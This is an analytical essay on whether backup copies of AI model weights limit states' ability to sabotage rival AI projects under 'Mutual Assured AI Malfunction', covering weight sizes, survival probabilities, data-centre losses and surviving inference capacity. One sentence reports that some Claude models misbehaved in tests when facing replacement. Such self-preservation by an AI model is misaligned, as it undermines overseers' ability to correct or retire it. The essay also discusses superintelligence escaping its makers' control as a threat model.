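# Backup copies of AI model weights and the closing window for stopping a rival's project

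## The argument that backups put a deadline on sabotage

Some strategists expect states to attack one another's AI projects, or at least threaten to, if a rival comes close to building a system powerful enough to upset the balance of power. But a trained AI model is a set of computer files. Anyone who holds the files can copy them, and the copies work as well as the original. Bombing a data centre therefore destroys a model only if there are no copies elsewhere. So a state that wants to keep a rival from having a particular model may have to act before those copies exist, which in practice means before or during training.

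### Weights, checkpoints and compute

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable values called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the network while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. When training ends, the weights encode nearly everything the model can do, and the software for running them is short and fairly standard by comparison. Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference.

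Training an AI model takes far more chips than running it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of only a few chips can run it. The weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, come to about one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive and takes about a quarter of an hour to send over a ten-gigabit connection.

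Long training runs on thousands of chips suffer crashes, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model from which training can resume. A checkpoint usually includes the optimizer state, data that the training algorithm needs to resume smoothly but that isn't needed for inference. Barnett points out that the weights also sit on many different chips at once during ordinary training. Routine engineering therefore leaves developers with many copies even if they have never considered foreign sabotage, although the copies may all be in one building.

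### Denial, and who is denying whom

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Barnett also works, defines deterrence as attaching a drawback to an action to make it less attractive. This can be done in two ways. In deterrence by denial, the other side expects the action to fail; the essay's example is arming an ally so that an invasion looks hopeless. In deterrence by punishment, the action might succeed, but the state that takes it ends up worse off anyway, for instance because of economic sanctions. In strategic studies, the distinction goes back at least to Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961).

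A rival can threaten to wreck an AI project's training run, which is a threat of denial, or to attack the country's ports or power stations in retaliation for the run, which is a threat of punishment. Backups can make denial harder, since the owner may still have the model after the attack, but they don't protect ports or power stations.

The word "denial" can be confusing here because both sides can claim to practise it. MIRI applies it to the saboteur, who deters a project by making it likely to fail. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applies it to the project's owner, who deters an attack by making it look unlikely to work. The owner's options include intercepting attacks, hiding or hardening the targets, and building in redundancy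 and the capacity to rebuild. Backup copies are a form of redundancy. Wildeford and Delaney also use "deterrence by denial" in the owner's sense in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in effect do the same in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, where they want the United States to discourage attacks by making its AI industry more resilient.

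From here on, "denial threat" means only the saboteur's threat to make a rival's AI project fail. The owner uses backups to protect against that threat.

Mueller cautions, however, that protection deters an attacker only if attacking takes significant resources or carries risk. When an attempt requires little and risks little, a rival has little reason to hold back, even if success is very unlikely. Some ways of attacking AI targets require very few resources. An owner with excellent backups could therefore still face a steady stream of cyberattacks and lose time to each one.

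### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known denial threat in this field is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They described a regime in which states deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any rival AI project that looks destabilizing.

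Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities across nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole access to such a system could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Those rivals could not rely on its promises to behave well; Russia, for example, would take little comfort from American assurances. A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would endanger other countries too. A rival therefore has a motive for sabotage whether it expects the project to succeed or to fail.

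Hendrycks and Khoja are especially alarmed by an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research autonomously and so build their own successors. A lead of a few months might then grow into one that nobody could close. They also think sabotage is currently feasible. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, cite the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's as precedents.

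MAIM calls for states to sabotage a rival's project preemptively, when it starts to look like an imminent threat, without waiting for the rival to attack. This is a large departure from nuclear deterrence, which rests on retaliation. Preemption is also why backups matter so much to MAIM. A threat to stop a project loses its force once the project has succeeded, whereas a state can retaliate late and still do the damage it threatened.

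In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the proposal is to work by breaking it into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives about 70% to the claim that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence, 60% to China then resorting to sabotage, and 60% to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. The product is roughly 25%. Delaney counts the second claim as true if the attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. That threshold is sensible for a forecast, but it is much lower than keeping a rival from ever having the model, and much of the disagreement about backups depends on which of these two goals people have in mind. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope to forestall a destabilizing project "for some years", until states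 can move to arrangements they can verify.

The proposal arranges its attacks as an escalation ladder, from quiet, narrow measures to open, broad ones. MIRI argues for escalating step by step because this gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker, who cannot be sure that the milder measures work, find out whether it needs the harsher ones. The table groups the measures by what they would hit.

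| Rung | Example | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a laboratory's plans and results | Information about the project, possibly including a copy of the weights |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrading a training run | Code and data, and through them the weights still in training |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre from a distance | Computers, and any files the intruder can erase |
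| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power supply | Computers, and whatever copies are in the building |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening assets unrelated to AI | The country at large, so this rung is punishment |

That list doesn't include people as targets, but other authors do. Delaney's own ranking puts the frequent assassination of leading researchers above unattributed sabotage and below missile strikes. Its top two entries are tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across a continent. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, counts investors as well as researchers among the possible targets.

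None of the ladder's rungs mainly targets finished weights in storage. Covert sabotage can spoil weights during training, and attacks on computers destroy the copies stored on them. The ladder fits a project that is still under way and depends on a large concentration of hardware, which is the case Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind. It fits less well once the weights are finished, because they are then a terabyte of data that could be stored anywhere.

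### The argument in four steps

The argument about backups can now take a more exact form:

1. Trained weights are cheap to copy.
2. Once copies sit in many places, an attacker cannot find and destroy them all.
3. Whoever holds a copy holds the capability.
4. So an attack meant to deny a rival the model must come before the copies spread.

The window for denial is the period in which an attack can still keep a rival from obtaining a given model. If the argument is right, this window closes once copies of the model have been dispersed, no matter how many missiles the attacker has left.

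Barnett makes a similar argument about how governments could restrain AI by agreement. Barnett advises preventing the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because afterwards nobody could confirm that every copy had been deleted, and governments would have to watch even small clusters of chips. The saboteur's problem differs because a saboteur needs to leave the rival without a usable copy, and may manage that without the convincing evidence an inspector would need that no copy remains.

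Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that model weights are easy to copy. But this doesn't mean they are stored in more than one place, and a developer worried about theft has good reason to keep few copies.

The second premise is most likely to hold for models whose weights are public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), existing copies cannot all be recalled once the weights are available for download; hosting sites can take a model down, but users can still find it elsewhere or keep it on their own machines. The premise is less certain for a secret government model, which might exist in only a handful of places. A few officials might know all of those places, and one of the officials might be a foreign spy. An attacker also might not need to find every copy if all of them share a weakness, such as dependence on one encryption key.

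The third premise is the most doubtful. It has some support, since a few chips are enough to run a frontier model, and Barnett worries in particular about models that can automate AI research, because they could drive rapid progress through inference alone. But a few chips can do only a little inference at a time. The intelligence recursion that worries Hendrycks and Khoja involves a huge number of AIs working on the next generation, which would take a great deal of hardware. Delaney raises a similar doubt about China, which might lack the compute to keep up even if it had the same models as the United States. "Capability" in the premise could mean getting useful answers from the model, which takes a copy and a modest cluster, or it could mean turning the model into national power. How much more the second takes depends on what the model can do, and Barnett allows that future methods could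 blur today's sharp distinction between training and inference.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to a given model. A strike that comes too late to deny a rival that model might still delay the next one, which would need a large data centre to train. MIRI doubts that even a timely attack on a training run achieves much beyond delay, because developers can return to the last good checkpoint.

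AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that the United States and China are both prone to misjudge each other's progress, and so to miss a decisive advance or sabotage something harmless. A deadline at the end of training makes it harder to know when to act, because the attacker has to judge an unfinished model. Even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and further work after the main training run can add abilities they did not foresee. Hendrycks and Khoja are less worried about timing, because they say most projections put the time from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. But the systems doing the research in a recursion are already trained, so by then their owner may well have copies of them elsewhere.

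## How copies accumulate and what it would take to destroy them all

The size of a weights file depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bytes the developer uses to store each one. (Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights.)

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. At two bytes each, for years the usual format, it takes up two terabytes. Developers can also reduce the weights to half a byte (four bits) each. This shrinks the file to half a terabyte, usually with a small loss of quality.

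The sizes of released models match this arithmetic. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters at two bytes each and takes up about 0.8 terabytes. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters, most of them at one byte, and takes up about 0.7 terabytes. Kimi K2, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion at one byte each, in line with the one terabyte that Barnett gives for the top open models of 2026. The leading American companies keep their parameter counts secret, and their best models could be several times larger. But even ten trillion parameters at two bytes each would take up 20 terabytes, which fits on one of the larger hard drives on sale.

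A checkpoint for resuming training is much bigger than the weights alone because it includes the optimizer state. The weights of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that an international research collaboration trained in 2022, took up 0.33 terabytes. A full checkpoint took up 2.3 terabytes, or about 13 bytes per parameter. The table applies the same ratio to a trillion-parameter model and shows how long each file would take to send over a connection running at full speed.

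| File | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| Full checkpoint, 1 trillion parameters | 13 TB | 29 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 10 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 20 TB | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |

Storage is cheap too. At Amazon's 2025 list prices, a terabyte cost about $23 a month in ordinary cloud storage and about $1 a month in the slowest archive, and sending it out of Amazon's cloud cost about $90. Twenty copies of a one-terabyte model in ordinary storage would cost roughly $5,500 a year, a negligible amount for a company that can pay for a frontier training run. But if foreign spies want the model, every extra site also needs guards, vetted staff and its own computer security, and those costs,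 more than storage, might limit the number of copies.

### Where the copies come from

Training makes the first copies. A frontier model is too big for one chip's memory, so developers split it across a group of chips and run many such groups in parallel, each on different data. Every group works with the complete weights, and the groups pool their updates at each step to keep their versions identical. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 on up to 16,384 chips in 128 of these groups, so there were roughly 128 copies of the model at any moment. These copies were useless as backups because they were all in one cluster, and a chip's working memory loses its contents when the power fails.

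Checkpoints last longer because they are saved to disks or flash drives. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1, about one every three hours. With restarts that frequent, a developer keeps checkpoints close to the chips, where they reload quickly. Some old checkpoints stay in storage for months, for research or in case the team has to return to a point before a fault began. A checkpoint in the next room protects a project from broken chips but not from a bomb. To protect against that, someone has to send a copy to another site. This takes a few hours at most on a fast connection, but routine training doesn't require it.

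This may change as developers learn to spread a training run over several data centres. Barnett, who worries about runs on small clusters that no inspector is watching, points out that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on doing this efficiently. In one family of methods, which Google DeepMind calls DiLoCo, each location trains its own complete copy of the model, and the locations exchange updates only occasionally. An owner who trained a model this way would have copies at separate sites from the first day, even without planning to make backups.

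Once a company starts selling access to a model, the number of sites that store its weights can grow quickly. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said in a September 2025 report on technical faults that it serves Claude through its own platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, on three kinds of chip. According to Amazon's documentation, Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, has a separate account for each model's developer in every region where it operates, and Amazon copies the developer's software into those accounts. A model that runs in ten regions has to be stored in all ten, often on different continents and by a company that didn't train it.

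Governments add copies of their own. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so a model that serves them needs a copy inside the network. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that American agencies were already using its Claude Gov models in classified settings. In January 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. A copy there is harder to reach than one in a commercial data centre, and bombing the laboratory would be a far graver step.

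Companies also have reasons unrelated to foreign attack for keeping models they no longer sell. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. Some Claude models had also misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic thinks it possible that models have interests that matter morally. The company calls the promise a low-cost first step. It finds keeping old models open to the public expensive, since that cost rises roughly in line with the number of models. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) explains that Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first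 model to go through the full retirement process. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has since repeated the promise in the constitution it wrote for Claude.

The part of Anthropic's promise about internal use matters most to a saboteur, because a rival who fears an intelligence recursion is afraid of a model that does research inside the company and may never go on sale. But the promise is about how long the weights will last. Anthropic doesn't say how many copies it will keep or where, so a single copy on one disk would satisfy the promise.

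Developers don't publish which sites hold their weights, so any count is a guess. A commercial model on several clouds could easily be at dozens of sites. A new model that its developer uses only internally, or that a government has trained in secret, might be at two or three.

### The odds that one copy survives

How much those numbers matter takes a little probability to work out. Suppose the weights are at *n* sites, and the attacker has a probability *q* of destroying the copy at each one. Suppose also that the outcomes are independent, so that success at one site makes success at the next neither more nor less likely. The attacker then destroys every copy with probability *q* multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance that at least one copy survives is

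P(survival) = 1 − *qⁿ*

Suppose *q*, the attacker's chance of destroying any given site, is 0.8, which would be a high success rate against defended targets. With a single site, the model has a 20% chance of surviving. With ten sites, the attacker's chance of destroying all of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the model's chance of surviving is about 89%. With twenty sites, it is about 99%.

To have even a 50% chance of destroying all ten copies, an attacker needs a 93% chance of success at each site, and to have a 90% chance, it needs 99% at each. Few military planners would promise such odds for one heavily defended building, let alone ten in different countries.

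A "site" in this formula is a place that the attacker has to deal with separately. Fifty copies in one building count as one site, which is why the 128 copies in Meta's cluster added so little protection. Two buildings that share a power supply also count as one site if the attacker plans to cut the power for good, although cutting the power only stops a model from running and doesn't erase a disk.

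Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A common-mode failure is a single cause that disables every copy at once, such as the loss of the one key that decrypts them all. If such a failure happens with probability *c*, the formula becomes

P(survival) = (1 − *c*) × (1 − *qⁿ*)

As *n* grows, *qⁿ* shrinks towards zero and the expression approaches its upper limit of 1 − *c*. The table shows the effect of a 10% common-mode risk when *q* is 0.8.

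| Sites | Survival, no common-mode risk | Survival, 10% common-mode risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 3 | 49% | 44% |
| 5 | 67% | 61% |
| 10 | 89% | 80% |
| 20 | 99% | 89% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 90% |

Going from three sites to ten helps the owner a lot in either column. Going from twenty to fifty helps very little if there is a 10% chance that a single cause will destroy every copy, and the owner would do better to reduce that risk.

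Computer networks are prone to failures of this kind. In 2017 NotPetya, a piece of Russian malware aimed at Ukraine, spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that record who may use which parts of a network. Each copied updates from the others, and the company relied on them to back one another up, but the malware wiped nearly all of them together. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that Maersk rebuilt its network from a single controller in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the malware struck.

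Accidents can also destroy several copies at once. In 2024 a mistake in setting up a Google Cloud account deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, in both locations where Google kept duplicates. UniSuper recovered because it also had backups with another company. The copies in Ghana and at the second company added little to the total, but they survived because they weren't exposed to the failure that destroyed the others. An owner of model weights who wanted a low *c* would want at least one copy offline, under different administrators and preferably in another country.

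If a saboteur quietly damages the model during training, every copy made afterwards contains the damage, whatever the backup policy. Checkpoints saved before the sabotage would still help, but only if the owner notices the problem and can tell which checkpoints are clean.

### Finding every site

So far, *q* has combined two tasks. The attacker has to find a site and then destroy what is in it, so

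*q* = probability of finding the site × probability of destroying the copy there

An attacker with perfect weapons who has an 80% chance of finding each site is no better off than one who knows every site and destroys 80% of them. If even one site stays completely unknown to the attacker and no common-mode failure occurs, the model is certain to survive, so secrecy alone can be enough to protect it.

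Big data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city and satellites can watch them being built. A site that only stores a model has neither problem, and can be as small as a drive in a safe, which needs no power. A real collection of copies would probably include both kinds of site, and a single well-hidden copy can greatly improve the model's chance of survival. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of nine data centres, the model has a 9% chance of surviving. Adding one obscure vault that the attacker has only a 10% chance of destroying raises this to 91%, slightly above the 89% for ten sites that each have an 80% chance of being destroyed.

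But secrecy has its own common-mode failure, because the owner needs people who know where the copies are. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a spy has given the attacker the full list of ten sites. The attacker destroys each copy with a probability of 0.95 with the list and 0.5 without it. Putting the average, 0.635, into the simple formula gives the model a 99% chance of survival, but the true figure is 82%. The model is almost sure to survive if there is no spy, but has only a 40% chance if there is one, because the list exposes all ten sites at once.

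A spy would help much less against a model in commercial use, where the attacker would have to strike Amazon's and Google's data centres on several continents as well as government networks. The attack would also have to be quick, because a two-day campaign would give the owner time to send a one-terabyte file to new sites, increasing *n* during the attack.

### What happened when data centres burned or came under fire

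Several data centres have been lost to fire or war since 2021. These losses are evidence about how ordinary owners back up their data and which backups fail. They are only weak evidence about a determined search for every copy of one file, because nobody was attempting that.

On the night of 9 to 10 March 2021, a fire started on the ground floor of SBG2, one of four adjacent data centres that the French cloud company OVHcloud had in Strasbourg. BEA-RI's *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du stockage de données OVH* (2022), the official French investigation, found that the fire spread quickly through the whole building and partly destroyed four of the twelve rooms in neighbouring SBG1. Firefighting also required switching off the other two data centres, according to the database company ScyllaDB (2021). BTW Media reports that the disruption affected about 65,000 customers.

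Whether those customers lost data for good depended mostly on what they had bought. OVHcloud said that many of the customers who lost data hadn't chosen its optional backup. But BTW Media found in the company's registration document that a backup could sit in the same data centre as the original, so a customer could have paid for a second copy and still had only one site. Behr reported for the technology site Digit that the makers of the video game Rust lost 25 servers and warned that some players' data was gone for good. The travel company Kiwi.com kept running through the fire because it had replicated its database at other locations, according to ScyllaDB. ScyllaDB had sold Kiwi.com the database and had every reason to publicise the success, but few would dispute that keeping copies at other sites protects data.

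On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery exploded at the National Information Resources Service, a South Korean state data centre in Daejeon, while workers were replacing the batteries of its emergency power supply. The fire brought down 96 government systems. According to Tom's Hardware, 95 of them had backups. The exception was G-Drive, an internal cloud where officials kept their working files, and the fire destroyed its 858 terabytes of data.

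Officials explained that G-Drive was too large to back up. An AI developer couldn't give that reason, since 858 terabytes would hold more than 800 copies of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. But a surviving file is worth less while its owner has nothing to run it on, as the other 95 systems illustrate. The data in most of them survived, but the services built on it stopped. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports, citing a member of parliament, that 28 of the centre's 647 systems had a standby server ready to take over, and that none of the 96 that burned did. The government set about rebuilding the burned systems in the cloud of another state data centre, in Daegu, and first expected to need up to two weeks, according to the same newspaper's *Fifth-Floor Data Center at NIRS Destroyed by Fire, All Core Systems Halted*.

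Ukraine had better luck with its timing. Its law required the government to keep much of its data on servers inside the country until parliament relaxed the rule about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. Ministries then began moving land, tax and population registers to foreign clouds. Networks were too slow for this much data, so Amazon sent in rugged, suitcase-sized storage devices, and by the end of the year it had taken in more than ten petabytes, or ten thousand terabytes. Microsoft, which also hosted Ukrainian data, reported in June 2022 that Russia had aimed an early cruise missile attack at a government data centre. The state kept working, which Microsoft attributed to its having spread its systems across data centres elsewhere in Europe. Both companies were advertising their own services, but the registers did survive. Most of the move happened after the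 war had begun, so Russia might have done more damage with a heavier attack on government servers in the first days.

Storing a backup abroad protects it from most missiles, but an attacker with a stolen password may still be able to delete it. In December 2024 hackers knocked out registers run by Ukraine's justice ministry, and a pro-Russian group claimed to have also deleted the backups in Poland. The ministry restored the registers over the following weeks, so either the claim was false or another copy existed.

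The clearest wartime case comes from the Persian Gulf. Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones directly struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. In Bahrain, a strike close to a third AWS data centre damaged it. AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the zones in a region are meant to back one another up after a local failure such as a fire or a power cut, while customers are responsible for their own remote backups. It reports that two of the three Emirati zones were knocked out together, which was more than the usual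 disaster recovery plans allowed for.

In *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, Markovic (2026) recounts that a second Bahraini zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones. Besides causing fire and blast damage, the strikes cut the power, and water from fire-suppression systems did further damage in some places.

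The Bahrain case is a common-mode failure of the kind the formula describes. Two zones were separate sites for a customer worried about fire, since a fire in one had no effect on the other, but in a war they were closer to a single site because both were within range of the same enemy for months. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports AWS's explanation that the damage exceeded what multi-zone services are designed to withstand. Because the same two copies can be nearly independent under one threat and almost completely dependent under another, *c* has no fixed value, and an owner has to estimate it for the particular attacker it fears.

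Most customers nonetheless re-established themselves in other regions by restoring backups or copying out data that was still accessible, according to an AWS statement that Haranas (2026) quotes in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. In Bahrain they had about a month between the first damage and the loss of the region. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who claimed responsibility, said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, and nothing suggests that they were trying to erase any particular data. An attacker trying to erase a model would not want to leave a month between strikes. But if the owner were also running the model in Frankfurt or Virginia, those copies would survive even a strike that destroyed every copy in the Gulf.

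American and Israeli strikes hit computing sites in Iran during the same war, though less is known about the data there. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) reports that a missile destroyed the center on 11 March. But according to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026), Iran's military said the target, on the same street, was a bank branch, so the building may not have been a data centre.

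The attack on Sharif University of Technology, Iran's leading engineering school, came closer to the case strategists have in mind. An airstrike hit its Information and Communication Technology Center on 6 April. An open letter from the president of Sharif University of Technology (2026) says the university lost servers and research data built up over decades. *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* (Hearst, 2026) adds that staff at an AI centre there had spent two years training models in Persian, and that most of the centre's equipment was gone, according to a student who worked there.

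Neither the president nor the student said whether anyone had copies of the models elsewhere. A university cut off by sanctions can probably train only fairly small models, which would fit on a laptop, so one researcher who had taken the files home could have saved them. The attackers could use aerial photographs to check that they had wrecked the building, but not to find out whether such a laptop existed.

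## What a surviving copy can do without its original data centre

The third premise of the backup argument is that whoever has a copy of a model has its capability. This is nearly true of a small model, which a researcher could take home on a laptop and run on the same laptop. But a frontier model needs specialised machines to do any useful work, and a great many of them to do as much work as it did before the attack.

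### What it takes to run one instance

An instance is one working copy of a model, loaded onto a group of chips and ready to answer requests. The minimum number of chips depends mostly on memory, because together they have to hold all the weights and a cache of the model's intermediate results for each conversation in progress.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored at four bits, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured the files at 1,561 gigabytes. They fit in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which has about 2,300 gigabytes. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, recommends that server as the easiest way to run K3. Eight of the older B200 chips don't have enough memory for the weights, so K3 needs at least 16 of those.

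Barnett's estimate that a frontier model can run on "only a few" chips therefore holds up if "a few" means between eight and 32. Hyperstack needed 32 because it used the H100, a chip from 2022. It rented out all 32 for $64 an hour, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. The best secret models may be larger, but even a model with ten trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fit in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

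Developers who serve many customers use much bigger groups of chips. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its weights are divided into 896 blocks, called experts, and only 16 of them process each token (a short piece of text, about three quarters of a word). When few people are using the model, the chips spend most of their time fetching weights from memory and do little computation with them. A larger group pools more requests, so each expert processes more tokens each time the chips load its weights. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running K3's smaller predecessor on 128 chips for this reason, and Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 for K3. According to *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 uses 320 chips just for the stage that generates the text. An owner who has lost most of its chips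 can do without this efficiency, but each answer will use more of the remaining chips' time.

Power is a minor problem for a single instance. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100, slightly less than an average American home uses. A small diesel generator could run 16 H100s.

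Software and staff may matter more than electricity. K3's design was unusual enough that the vLLM team had to rework how their program manages memory, and they began before the weights were public. Anyone can now use their changes. Outside developers can't do this work for a secret model, so its owner needs the original serving code and engineers who understand it. The code is small enough to store with the weights in every backup. The engineers are harder to replace, and a team starting with only the weights might need weeks to get a large model running well.

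Owners without a proper cluster can use cheaper, improvised setups. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) proposes splitting a large model between ordinary processors and AI chips to narrow what it calls a substantial gap between local machines and cloud services. Slow answers are still useful for some purposes, such as planning an operation. But some models do better on hard problems when they run for longer, and Barnett notes that if the dangerous uses need a lot of this extra computation, they may be feasible only on large clusters.

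### Why training takes so much more

The 10,000 or 100,000 chips in Barnett's estimate for training reflect how much more text that job involves. Engineers estimate the number of arithmetic operations with two rules of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

inference operations ≈ 2 × *N* × *T*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, and *T* is the number of tokens the model processes in use. Training takes three times as much computation per token as using the model because, after each prediction, the algorithm goes back through the network to calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the prediction.

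Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about three times as much computing per token as inference, so the run took about as much computing as 45 trillion tokens of inference. The vLLM team's top speed for a single user of K3 is 370 tokens a second, on 16 chips. At that rate, 45 trillion tokens would take about 3,900 years. Developers use thousands of chips at once to finish a training run in months, but one small group of chips can produce in seconds the few thousand tokens a user may want.

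Running a model at the smallest useful scale takes much less computing power than training it, but the difference disappears when a company has enough customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly in 2025 between inference and research, which includes training. A copy on 16 chips gives its owner the model's skills, but it can't serve the billion people that the original fleet did.

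The owner of a surviving model can train it further without the old optimizer state, because developers normally start a new phase of training with a fresh one. But adjusting all the weights requires enough memory to hold that new state. If Kimi K3 needed 13 bytes per parameter, as BLOOM did, its training state would come to 36 terabytes and fill the memory of about 126 B300s, compared with the eight that can run it. Methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones need far less memory. The software for further training can be public too. On the day K3's weights came out, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced a free program for training it by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the algorithm rewards good results.

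To finish an interrupted run or train a successor, the owner also needs the training data, the code and preferably the records of past experiments. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up roughly 60 terabytes, so all of this is as easy to back up as a checkpoint. The computing cluster is the only essential part that can't be backed up.

### What 5,000 chips could do

If an owner ran its model on 100,000 chips and an attack left 5% of them working, it would have 5,000 chips. These could run 69 instances of the model if each instance needs 72 chips, or 312 if each needs 16. This assumes that the surviving chips have power, cooling and fast connections, and that they are in groups large enough to hold the model. If they were scattered in groups of four, they would be hard to use at all.

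Each instance can work on many tasks at once, so these figures understate the labour available. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a rough calculation from 2025, estimates that inference on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s can match the work of 7 million people on the tasks that AI can do. The 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million people. The central estimate works out to about 15 people per chip. Epoch's later estimates imply that OpenAI had about one inference chip for every 1,150 users at the end of 2025. The table applies both ratios to the example, treating every chip as an H100.

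| Share surviving | Chips | Instances | Equivalent workers | Or users served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 13 to 62 | 15,000 | 1.1 million |
| 5% | 5,000 | 69 to 312 | 73,000 | 5.7 million |
| 20% | 20,000 | 277 to 1,250 | 290,000 | 23 million |
| 100% | 100,000 | 1,388 to 6,250 | 1.5 million | 115 million |

The last two columns are alternatives, since the same chips can't do both jobs at once. Newer chips would raise the numbers several times over, and larger models or longer tasks would lower them. Given Epoch's interval, the figure of 73,000 workers could be as low as 4,000 or as high as 3 million.

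Even the low end would be a large force for cyber operations. US Cyber Command's main operational teams, by comparison, have about 6,000 people. Copies of an AI can work in parallel to find software flaws and write code to exploit them, and one good flaw may be worth more than a thousand mediocre ones. The surviving copies would still need people to choose targets and a way into the targets' networks, and they would face defenders whose own data centres were intact. But if a state attacks a rival's AI because it fears the rival's hackers, destroying 95% of the chips probably wouldn't reduce that threat much.

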